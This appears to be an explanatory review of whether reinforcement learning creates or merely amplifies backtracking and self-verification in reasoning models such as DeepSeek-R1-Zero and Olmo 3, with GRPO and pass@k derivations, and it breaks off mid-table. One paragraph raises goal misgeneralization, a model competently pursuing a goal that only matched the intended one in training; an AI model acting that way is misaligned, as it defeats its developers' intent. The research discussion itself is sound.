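# Backtracking and Self-Verification in Reasoning Models: Amplified from Pretraining or Newly Learned Optimization?

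## Reasoning models, their training stages and the behaviors in question

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 brought these models to public attention in 2024. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first highly capable one to show its full traces. An ordinary chat model given a hard algebra problem tends to follow one approach to the end, whether or not it is right. A reasoning model, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes, often checks a result, drops a failed approach and tries another before it settles on an answer.

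Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage near the end of training, produces backtracking and self-verification or only makes them more common and better timed. On the second view, the model picked up these habits much earlier, from the enormous amount of text in which people correct themselves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, describe a literature split roughly along this line and attribute much of the disagreement to training data that nobody outside the companies can inspect.

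### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model receives trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model gets a correction for every token, but these corrections don't measure whether the text is true or its arguments are sound. However, the text includes forum threads in which someone spots a mistake in a proof, and a model that predicts such threads well has to predict what people write after a mistake.

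Mid-training keeps the next-token prediction objective but changes the data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. It uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), usually with more mathematics, code and instruction-formatted text mixed into general data. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) say in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that the stage is now normal in frontier models. In their recipe at NVIDIA, a tenth of the tokens come from recordings of AI agents at work, which they include partly to teach recovery from failures.

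The Allen Institute for AI has given the clearest public view of this stage by releasing the data for every step of its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then a shorter run on long documents. For the mid-training data, they had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, write reasoning traces for tasks that exercise seven chosen abilities, including backtracking and backward chaining. In small trial runs, adding these traces to an already strong mix of mathematics and code raised scores on one mathematics benchmark by about 14 points.

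"Base model" usually means the model after pretraining and any mid-training, but before instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. So the base model of Olmo 3 has already been trained on another model's examples of backtracking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the purpose of mid-training as instilling verification, backtracking and the splitting of problems into subgoals, which reinforcement learning later amplifies. Finding a behavior in a recent base model therefore doesn't show that the behavior came from human writing. Even plain web data contains some model-written text. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that some pages in the pretraining corpus of DeepSeek-V3-Base held many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it added none on purpose.

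Supervised fine-tuning gives the model worked examples to imitate. It is called distillation when another model, the teacher, wrote the reasoning traces in those examples for the student to learn from. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives the training loss as −log p(r, y | x), summed over the examples, where x is the problem, r the trace and y the answer. Minimizing this loss makes the teacher's whole text more probable. The student again gets one correction per token, so it learns where the teacher wrote "wait" and went back. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models this way, with about 800,000 examples. A distilled model that backtracks may be copying its teacher, so its behavior is poor evidence about what reinforcement learning can create.

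Outcome reinforcement learning trains a model on its own sampled solutions, using a program to score the final answers. For mathematics, DeepSeek gave a reward of 1 when the answer matched the reference and 0 when it didn't. The model receives only one number for a trace that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, with no indication of which steps contributed to the result and no example of a good trace to copy.

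In practice, developers combine these stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that DeepSeek's and Qwen's published accounts both put imitation before reinforcement. R1 goes through this sequence twice, so its habits come from both kinds of training. Its chatty first-person voice, for example, goes back to examples that human annotators rewrote in a conversational style and a language model then extended. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers use zero-RL, which applies outcome reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's experimental forerunner. Ettinger and colleagues also released zero-RL versions of Olmo 3 so that others could study this effect with access to the earlier training data.

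### How group-based training works

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Variants are still in use, including one described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). A single GRPO step goes roughly as follows.

1. Take a problem and sample a group of solutions from the current model. For R1-Zero the group had 16.
2. Score each solution, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
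3. Subtract the group's average score from each solution's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage: A = (r − mean) / std.
4. Adjust the model so that solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

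Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Correct solutions are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87.

The common version of the method gives every token in a solution the same advantage. A pointless detour in a correct solution is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Useful steps are favored only over many groups, because they appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. A model can thus come to check its work more often without any reward for checking itself.

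If all 16 solutions are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups. The method can only reinforce what appears in the model's own samples, which is the main reason to expect amplification from it. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each starting from the previous step's model, and many small shifts can add up to text the original model would almost never have produced.

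### Measuring success with pass@k

Much of the evidence turns on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct. If the model solves a given problem with a fixed probability p on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.25 and k = 10, the chance that all ten tries fail is 0.75^10, or about 0.06, so pass@10 is about 0.94. If training raises p to 0.75, pass@1 triples, but pass@10 rises only from about 0.94 to nearly 1. Large k is of interest because a gain at k = 1 may only mean that the model now does reliably what it used to do occasionally.

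Benchmark scores average over many problems, but the formula applies to each problem separately. If a model solves one problem half the time and never solves another, its average pass@1 is 0.25, as before, but its average pass@10 is about 0.50 and stays there with more samples.

In practice p is unknown, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. They instead draw n samples, where n is larger than k (they use 200), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible k-sample draws from the n samples that contain no correct solution.

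### The four behaviors

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) identified four behaviors that later work has repeatedly examined. It studied them in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The examples below show what each behavior might look like in a trace for that puzzle.

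- Verification is checking an intermediate or final result against what the problem requires: "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32, which is the target."
- Backtracking is abandoning the current line of work and returning to an earlier point: "30 + 25 is 55, and 3 and 4 can't bring that to 32, so go back and subtract instead."
- Subgoal setting is naming an intermediate result to aim for: "First get something small out of 30 and 25, then deal with the 3 and the 4."
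- Backward chaining is reasoning from the goal toward the starting point: "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers need to make 8."

The categories overlap. The last example also sets a subgoal, and a failed check usually leads straight into backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the behaviors in their traces, so their counts depend on how that model applied the categories.

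Counting words is an easier but less reliable way to detect these behaviors. "Wait" often accompanies backtracking or verification, but a model can write it and then continue as before. A model can also check its work without using such a word. In one training run that Gandhi and colleagues report, the model at first commented on its attempts, writing for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high. Late in the run, it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until one worked.

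### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1-Zero drew public attention to the question of where these behaviors come from. DeepSeek trained the model from DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding correct answers and the use of the right tags around the reasoning and the answer. During training, average accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. In one trace from partway through training, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree polynomial, then broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the problem again.

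Many people understandably concluded that reinforcement learning had created self-correction, because nobody had fine-tuned the model on examples of reflection and the reward didn't depend on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek itself wrote that the model had developed its strategies autonomously once it had the right incentives. The news site BGR titled its story *Developers caught DeepSeek R1 having an aha moment on its own*. In the research literature, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes the behaviors as emerging "organically without explicit instruction", and Marjanović and colleagues also credit them purely to reinforcement learning. Within days several groups reported the same "aha moment" in much smaller models. By February 7 Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had published a dissent titled *There May Not be Aha Moment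 in R1-Zero-like Training*.

DeepSeek's word counts are less conclusive than the anecdote. DeepSeek counted ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, and the total rose five- to sevenfold over training. But the ten include "but" and "however", and longer responses tend to contain more of every word. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and reports that response length and accuracy both jumped at that point, so the new limit may have contributed to the surge. In the part of the famous trace that DeepSeek published, the model restarts with the same squaring step it had just used.

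Before *DeepSeek-R1* was published in *Nature* in September 2025, the team responded to reviewers by toning down its humanlike descriptions of the model and adding detail about the training data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* states that the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base included a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that the model could already generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning picks out and strengthens the good ones. This is close to the amplification view, although DeepSeek's original report had done most to spread the view that these behaviors are newly learned. Other researchers have since found self-reflection in the outputs of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

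This history raises three questions. Were the behaviors present in the model before reinforcement learning began? Do they amount to learned optimization, meaning that training has produced a model that itself searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents? And does the answer to either question change the risk of goal misgeneralization, in which a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training? Experiments can largely settle the first question, but the answers to the other two depend partly on what one counts as search and as an objective.

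## What it means to amplify a behavior rather than learn a new one

Whether a base model already had backtracking and verification depends on what counts as having a behavior and what kind of change counts as new. For example, a model might solve equations and occasionally check a result by substituting it back into the equation. Reinforcement learning could change this model in at least four ways.

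- Amplification: the model checks more often. It used to check 5% of its solutions and now checks half of them, in the same way as before.
- Selection: the model matches the behavior to the problem. It may check no more often overall, but it now checks long calculations, where it tends to slip, and skips one-line problems.
- Composition: the model joins skills it already has into a procedure it could not reliably carry out before. It could already substitute a value and could already redo a step when told to. Now it substitutes, notices a mismatch, finds the faulty step and restarts from there.
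- Acquisition: the model gains a component skill that it lacked. It could not multiply fractions even when the prompt asked for nothing else, and now it can.

Counting how often a model checks its work can detect amplification but miss selection. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that letting an RL-trained model choose a small number of a base model's tokens improved accuracy, but fixed rules that made the base model write "Wait" far more often did not reproduce that gain. Composition is also distinct from acquisition in practice. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

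### Why "could already do it" needs a sampling budget

A language model draws each token from a probability distribution computed by the softmax function, which never gives a token exactly zero probability. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has some chance of appearing. An untrained network that chose evenly among 100,000 tokens would write any given 200-token proof with probability 10^−1000. If any nonzero probability counted as already having a behavior, that network could already prove the theorem, and training could never produce a new behavior.

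A claim about what a base model can do has to include the number of samples drawn. The pass@k formula applies here too, with the behavior in place of a correct answer. A behavior that occurs once in a thousand samples has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 samples, a 63% chance in 1,000 and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. Two researchers could test the same model and disagree about whether the behavior is there because one of them drew more samples. Even a large number of samples can't prove that a behavior is absent. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of about 0.037%, or one in 2,700.

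Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term "accessible support" for the behaviors a model can practically produce within finite sampling and training budgets. They call a change within this set elicitation and a change to the set itself creation, whether the method is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They distinguish rare behaviors, which more sampling will produce, from behaviors behind "barriers", which require a series of improbable intermediate steps. They concede that accessible support has no unique estimator, so the line between elicitation and creation depends on the budget.

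When asking what training can amplify, it is natural to count all the samples drawn during the training run. R1-Zero drew 16 samples per problem, and a behavior that occurs once in a thousand samples would appear in only about one such group in 63. Over tens of thousands of groups, however, it would appear hundreds of times, while a behavior that occurs once in a trillion samples would almost certainly never appear. The frequency of a behavior should also be measured separately from the frequency of correct solutions, because a base model may check its work in a tenth of its attempts at a hard problem and still never solve it.

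### How comparing samples favors a behavior

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studies a model trained on an artificial rewriting language, where reinforcement learning built shortcuts that the pretrained model almost never produced. As part of that study, the paper derives GRPO's indirect effect on a behavior such as verification.

Suppose the model draws G samples for one problem and n of them are correct. GRPO then gives each correct sample an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each incorrect one −√(n/(G − n)). Now let k+ be the number of correct samples that show the behavior and k− the number of incorrect ones that do. Adding up the advantages of all the samples that show it gives

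k+ √((G − n)/n) − k− √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × [k+/n − k−/(G − n)]

The term in brackets is the share of correct samples that show the behavior minus the share of incorrect samples that do. The factor in front of it is positive, so the sign of this difference determines whether training makes the behavior more or less likely.

With G = 8, n = 4, k+ = 3 and k− = 1, the bracket is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so training makes the behavior more probable. Adding the advantages directly gives the same result. Each correct sample has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1, so the total over the samples that show the behavior is 3 − 1 = 2, which equals √16 × 1/2. If all four incorrect samples had shown the behavior, the bracket would be 3/4 − 1 = −1/4, and training would suppress a behavior that most correct solutions contained. Rejection fine-tuning imitates only the correct samples, so it would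 copy the behavior even in that case.

All the samples in a group answer the same problem, so a behavior can't become more common merely because the model uses it on easier problems. It can still become more common if it accompanies correct solutions without contributing to them. The derivation is only a guide to the direction of change, since it leaves out clipping, the penalty for drifting from the reference model and differences between tokens. If no sample shows the behavior, k+ and k− are both zero, so the behavior could increase only as a side effect of other changes to the model.

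### Where training would end up

The expression above describes a single update. To find the end point, theorists usually study an idealized objective, which is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the base model's. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that maximizes this objective:

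π*(y | x) = p0(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z

Here p0(y | x) is the base model's probability of writing solution y to problem x, R is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of every correct solution rises by a factor of exp(1/β) relative to that of every incorrect one. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so a correct solution that was 1,000 times rarer than the model's most likely incorrect one would become about 22 times more common. Li and Liu use this to explain why a behavior can seem to appear suddenly: once the reward advantage outweighs the rarity, probability shifts quickly toward text that the model almost never wrote before. A sudden appearance is therefore weak evidence that the behavior is new.

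As β shrinks toward zero, the probability of incorrect solutions goes to zero and the optimum becomes the base model conditioned on success. This is the same distribution you would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer. If c is the base model's success rate on the problem, each correct solution y has probability p0(y | x)/c. Wu and colleagues show that the correct solutions keep their relative proportions, so an approach that made up a tenth of the base model's correct solutions still makes up a tenth.

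This result has the same weakness as the nonzero-probability standard, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning only amplifies. The formula still holds when c is 10^−50, but no real training run would find such a solution by sampling. Knowing which distribution is best under the penalty doesn't establish whether training can reach it, or whether training would have to build up the solution in stages.

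### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model verifies its work in 5% of samples, and that its solutions are correct 60% of the time with verification and 40% of the time without it.

The overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.41. If only the correct solutions are kept, 0.03/0.41 of them, or about 7.3%, contain verification. This filtering multiplies the odds of verification by 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, from 5:95 to 7.5:95.

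One round has little effect, but suppose the model learns to verify at the new rate and then goes through the same selection again, on new problems with the same success rates. Each round multiplies the odds of verification by another 1.5. Verification appears in 21% of samples after four rounds, 47% after seven and 57% after eight. It has become more than eleven times as common, although the model does nothing that it didn't do before the first round. Accuracy has risen only from 41% to about 51%, because verification is no more effective than it was. DeepSeek counted a smaller rise, five- to sevenfold, in R1-Zero's reflection words, so the size of that rise alone can't show that training created a new behavior.

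The example needs fresh problems because conditioning a second time on success at the same problem changes nothing, since every remaining solution is already correct. The example also assumes that each reasoning pattern has a fixed success rate and that training changes only how often the model chooses each pattern. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) state this assumption explicitly in their own model of training in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. They adopted it after finding in experiments that the success rates of individual patterns sometimes barely moved while the mix of patterns shifted toward the successful ones. Because they report that this happened only sometimes, the assumption is a simplification.

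Under that assumption, the optimal frequency of a pattern is proportional to its base frequency times exp(success rate/β). In the example, any β below about 0.07 puts verification above 50%, and its frequency approaches 100% as β approaches zero, compared with only 7.3% in the base model conditioned on success. The two limits differ because the general optimum lets training make every solution correct, including those without verification, after which verifying has no further advantage. In the model of Chen, Li and Zou, training can't make unverified solutions more reliable, so verifying more often is the only way to improve. Real training presumably falls somewhere between, since a model can partly memorize answers to its training problems but needs general habits for new ones.

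Two things can slow the compounding. The first is a common but merely decent pattern, which Chen, Li and Zou show can delay progress for a very long time when the best pattern is rare. The second is the KL penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes GRPO with the penalty always measured against the original model and finds that the success rate settles at a fixed level above the base model's rate. Some long training runs, including the ProRL runs that Wu and colleagues examine, periodically replace the reference model with a newer copy, which allows the model to drift further.

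### When amplification is a side effect of selection

In the worked example, verification helps equally on every problem. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studies a task in which the best method depends on the problem. It uses arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, and replaces the digits with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't rely on ordinary arithmetic from pretraining.

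The task has two kinds of problem. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations, and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result, and asks for the starting number. For example, if some number plus 3 plus 1 equals 3 modulo 11, the starting number is 10. The model can reason in two ways. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, using an unknown x if necessary and solving for it at the end. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes the operations one at a time, which suits inversion problems. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but the less suitable one is awkward and error-prone.

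Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,048 worked examples with two to five operations. They trained one version on only forward reasoning, another on only backward reasoning, and a third on a mixture of the two, assigned at random regardless of problem type. They then applied GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on these harder problems before and after reinforcement learning.

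| Worked examples | All problems | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 → 58.3 | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 → 50.8 | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Mixed | 47.0 → 95.7 | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The forward-only model was the best of the three before reinforcement learning and gained almost nothing from it. The mixed model started ten points lower and finished near perfect. At first it chose its method roughly at random, so it often chose the wrong one. Within about 40 training steps, it used forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Neither single-method model discovered the other method.

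To study amplification, Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the mix of problems in the reinforcement learning data. When evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the data, forward reasoning rose to roughly the same share of the mixed model's solutions. In the 90% run, it went from about half of all solutions to about nine tenths because the model had learned which method suits which problem, and most of its problems suited forward reasoning. Someone who only counted methods might have concluded that training had strengthened a general habit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that amplification is a visible effect of selection, and suggest that the rise of backtracking in models like R1 may have the same cause.

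That explanation may be right, but the task favors it. Each type of problem has one clearly better method, whereas checking an answer could help a little on nearly everything. As the worked example shows, a generally useful behavior can become more common without the model learning when to use it. To distinguish these possibilities for backtracking, one would have to test whether the trained model backtracks more on the problems, or at the points in a solution, where it has gone wrong.

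Selection doesn't account for all the gains either. The backward-only model had no choice of method, yet its accuracy on inversion rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy improvement, meaning that the model carries out the same method more reliably over longer problems. If errors are independent and a typical problem has seven or eight operations, raising the success rate of each operation from about 88% to 99.5% would be enough to produce this gain. The improvement appeared only when the reinforcement learning problems were harder than the worked examples. When the reinforcement learning problems had two to five operations, the backward-only model got slightly worse on the hard problems, falling to 18.4% overall. The mixed model reached 60.0%, mainly by choosing its method better.

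Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition by chaining several small problems so that each answer fed into the next. When the worked examples included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when the examples included no such chains, even though the model could solve the parts separately. They acknowledge that this conflicts with other experiments in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills, but do not resolve the conflict.

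### Measuring what the base model has

To explain such conflicts, Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities depends on what the particular model can already do on the particular task. Two measurements taken before reinforcement learning are meant to capture this.

Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution. Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest practical k, and recommends reading some of the successes because a model can guess a short answer by luck. Primitive coverage is how well the model performs each component skill, or primitive, when it doesn't have to work out what to do next. The tester supplies the correct intermediate state, names the operation and records how often the model gets it right. The coverage score is the lowest rate among the required primitives, since one unreliable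 step can spoil the whole solution.

If coverage and support are both high, Qu expects amplification, with large gains at pass@1 and small ones at high k. If coverage is high but support is low, the task is composition-limited, meaning the model has the parts but rarely or never assembles them. If both are low, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs more supervised training or mid-training first. High support with low coverage suggests a measurement problem. The model may be solving the problem through steps other than those the tester identified, or it may have memorized the answer.

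Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 47213 gives 72134 and then 02134. Each test problem called for two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu trained three small models with different amounts of supervised practice, then gave each the same 150 GRPO updates. The reward required every intermediate string to be right, which is stricter than rewarding the final answer alone. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning.

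| Supervised practice | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

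After practice on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none combined them correctly in 64 tries at each of the 150 problems. Reinforcement learning then did not improve the two Qwen models. A hundred combined examples were enough to give them occasional successes, and reinforcement learning turned those into substantial gains. This agrees with what Krishnamurthy and colleagues found when they left chained problems out of the worked examples.

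Gemma was the exception, going from zero to 47.6% without seeing any combined examples. Qu then checked the training problems and found that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 samples each. Those few successes were apparently enough to start from. Someone who had measured only the test problems would have concluded that reinforcement learning created the skill from nothing. Whether to call the result amplification or composition is partly a choice of words. Correct combinations existed beforehand, but they were so rare that the model couldn't be said to have the procedure in any useful sense.

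Most of the predictive power in these results comes from support. The Qwen models that had mastered both operations did no better under reinforcement learning than those that knew only F, as long as neither produced complete solutions. Coverage seems to matter earlier, during supervised practice. After 100 combined examples, all three models had some successes if they already knew both operations, and none if they knew only F. The coverage test can also mislead, because models that saw G only within the 300 combined examples scored close to zero on G alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu accepts that the experiments don't establish that coverage predicts anything beyond what support already does, and that ordinary mathematics rarely divides into primitives as cleanly as rotating a string and adding 3.

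## Whether base models already check and revise their work

Researchers who ask whether base models already check their work have counted different things. Some count markers, which are words such as "wait". Others count judged behaviors, which are passages that a person or another language model classifies as checking or revising. Still others count successful corrections, where a model starts from faulty reasoning and still reaches the right answer. A model can score high on one count and near zero on another, and much of the apparent disagreement about base models comes from comparing different counts.

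### What each count can miss

A simple program can count words such as "wait" and divide by the length of the text, but the resulting rate can overstate or understate how often a model checks or revises its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning that wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." without reconsidering anything. In a solution printed in *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a small Qwen model works out a coefficient and then writes "Let's confirm this with Python code", a verification step that a search for "wait" would miss.

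A language-model judge can recognize a check however it is worded, but the judge's mistakes can reverse the direction of a trend. Kou and colleagues had ten annotators with PhD-level training agree on labels for 60 sentences from Olmo 3, some from before reinforcement learning and some from late in it. After weighting for how the sentences were sampled, the share that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language-model judge instead put the share at 26.0% before and 12.9% after, which would suggest that reinforcement learning halved the rate of revision. A second judge's estimates, 1.5% and 12.9%, were close to those from the human labels. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval around 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, but even the low end is above the starting rate.

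Successful corrections are easier to score, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. But a right answer doesn't show whether the model spotted the error, ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh, or guessed. Counting only successful corrections also leaves out checks that confirm a correct result and errors that the model notices but fails to fix.

### Early evidence from DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-2

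In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They gave it 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset in the prompt format DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Without that format, it was the least likely of the models they tested to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text, which they took as a sign that it was close to a pure text predictor.

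They searched the responses for 15 phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each response, and combined the two methods because each made mistakes that the other could catch. The phrase search wrongly flagged a response that said to increase k "and check again", which was only a step in trial and error. The judge wrongly flagged one that tried 496, found that it wasn't a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492.

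DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what Liu and colleagues call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. Answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. The stage direction looks like something people write online, though one example is weak evidence about where the behavior came from.

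The result shows that the behavior existed before reinforcement learning. It is less informative about how common the behavior was, because a question counted if any of its eight responses contained reflection. If each response independently had a 10% chance of containing reflection, about 57% of questions would count.

R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which it had reflected at least once, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reflect mainly when its attempt is already going badly.

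A month later, the company Essential AI looked for the same behavior during pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) covers 40 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The company took reasoning for six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, planted errors that led to a wrong answer, appended "Wait," and let each checkpoint continue. A second version used wrong solutions that the models themselves had written. After only 38 billion tokens of training, one checkpoint with 7 billion parameters continued with "42.6 is not a whole number. Let's solve this step by step".

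The checkpoints corrected planted errors in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and their own errors in 154. However, a combination counted if the checkpoint corrected just one problem, and one of the sets with planted errors held 8,223 problems. Essential AI also counted every correct answer as some kind of reflection, even when the model never mentioned an error and might simply have known the answer, as on a trivia question.

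The trends across checkpoints are more informative than these totals. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the logarithm of pretraining compute had a correlation of 0.84 with both accuracy after planted errors and the rate at which models explicitly pointed out those errors. When the errors were the model's own, the correlation was much stronger for pointing out an error (0.75) than for reaching the right answer (0.26). Part of this gap arises because, for the version with the models' own errors, Essential AI kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong.

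An obvious objection is that the experimenters supplied the "Wait,". Essential AI therefore ran one control with no cue at all and another with the cue "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a cue, checkpoints with more pretraining overcame more of the planted errors. Accuracy with the plain "Wait," fell between the two controls and closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A

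Here e is the share of responses in which the model explicitly points out an error, B is its accuracy when the cue states that there is a mistake, and A is its accuracy with no cue, counting only answers that don't mention an error. Suppose a checkpoint points out an error 40% of the time, with B at 50% and A at 10%. The formula then predicts 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. So a model does about as well after pointing out an error as it does when told there is one, and otherwise about as well as it does with no cue. The cue clearly raises accuracy, because nothing else differs between the conditions. The explanation that it works by getting the model to point out errors explicitly is an inference from how well the formula fits.

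These experiments show that partly trained models can often reconsider their work when prompted. They don't show how often a base model would do so unprompted, which is what matters for reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on its own samples.

### Tracing "wait" through 120 models

Kou and colleagues measured how often 120 released or final models write "wait" without being prompted to, and followed some of them through their intermediate checkpoints. The models solved problems from MATH-500, a standard subset of MATH, and a program counted every spelling of "wait". A model counted as lacking the word if it wrote it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. The table gives some of the results before and after a stage of training.

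| Model | Stage of training | Accuracy, % | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation into Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | zero-RL | 21.4 → 75.8 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | zero-RL | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B | mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
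| Olmo 3 7B | long-document training | 35.7 → 51.2 | 4.03 → 4.94 |
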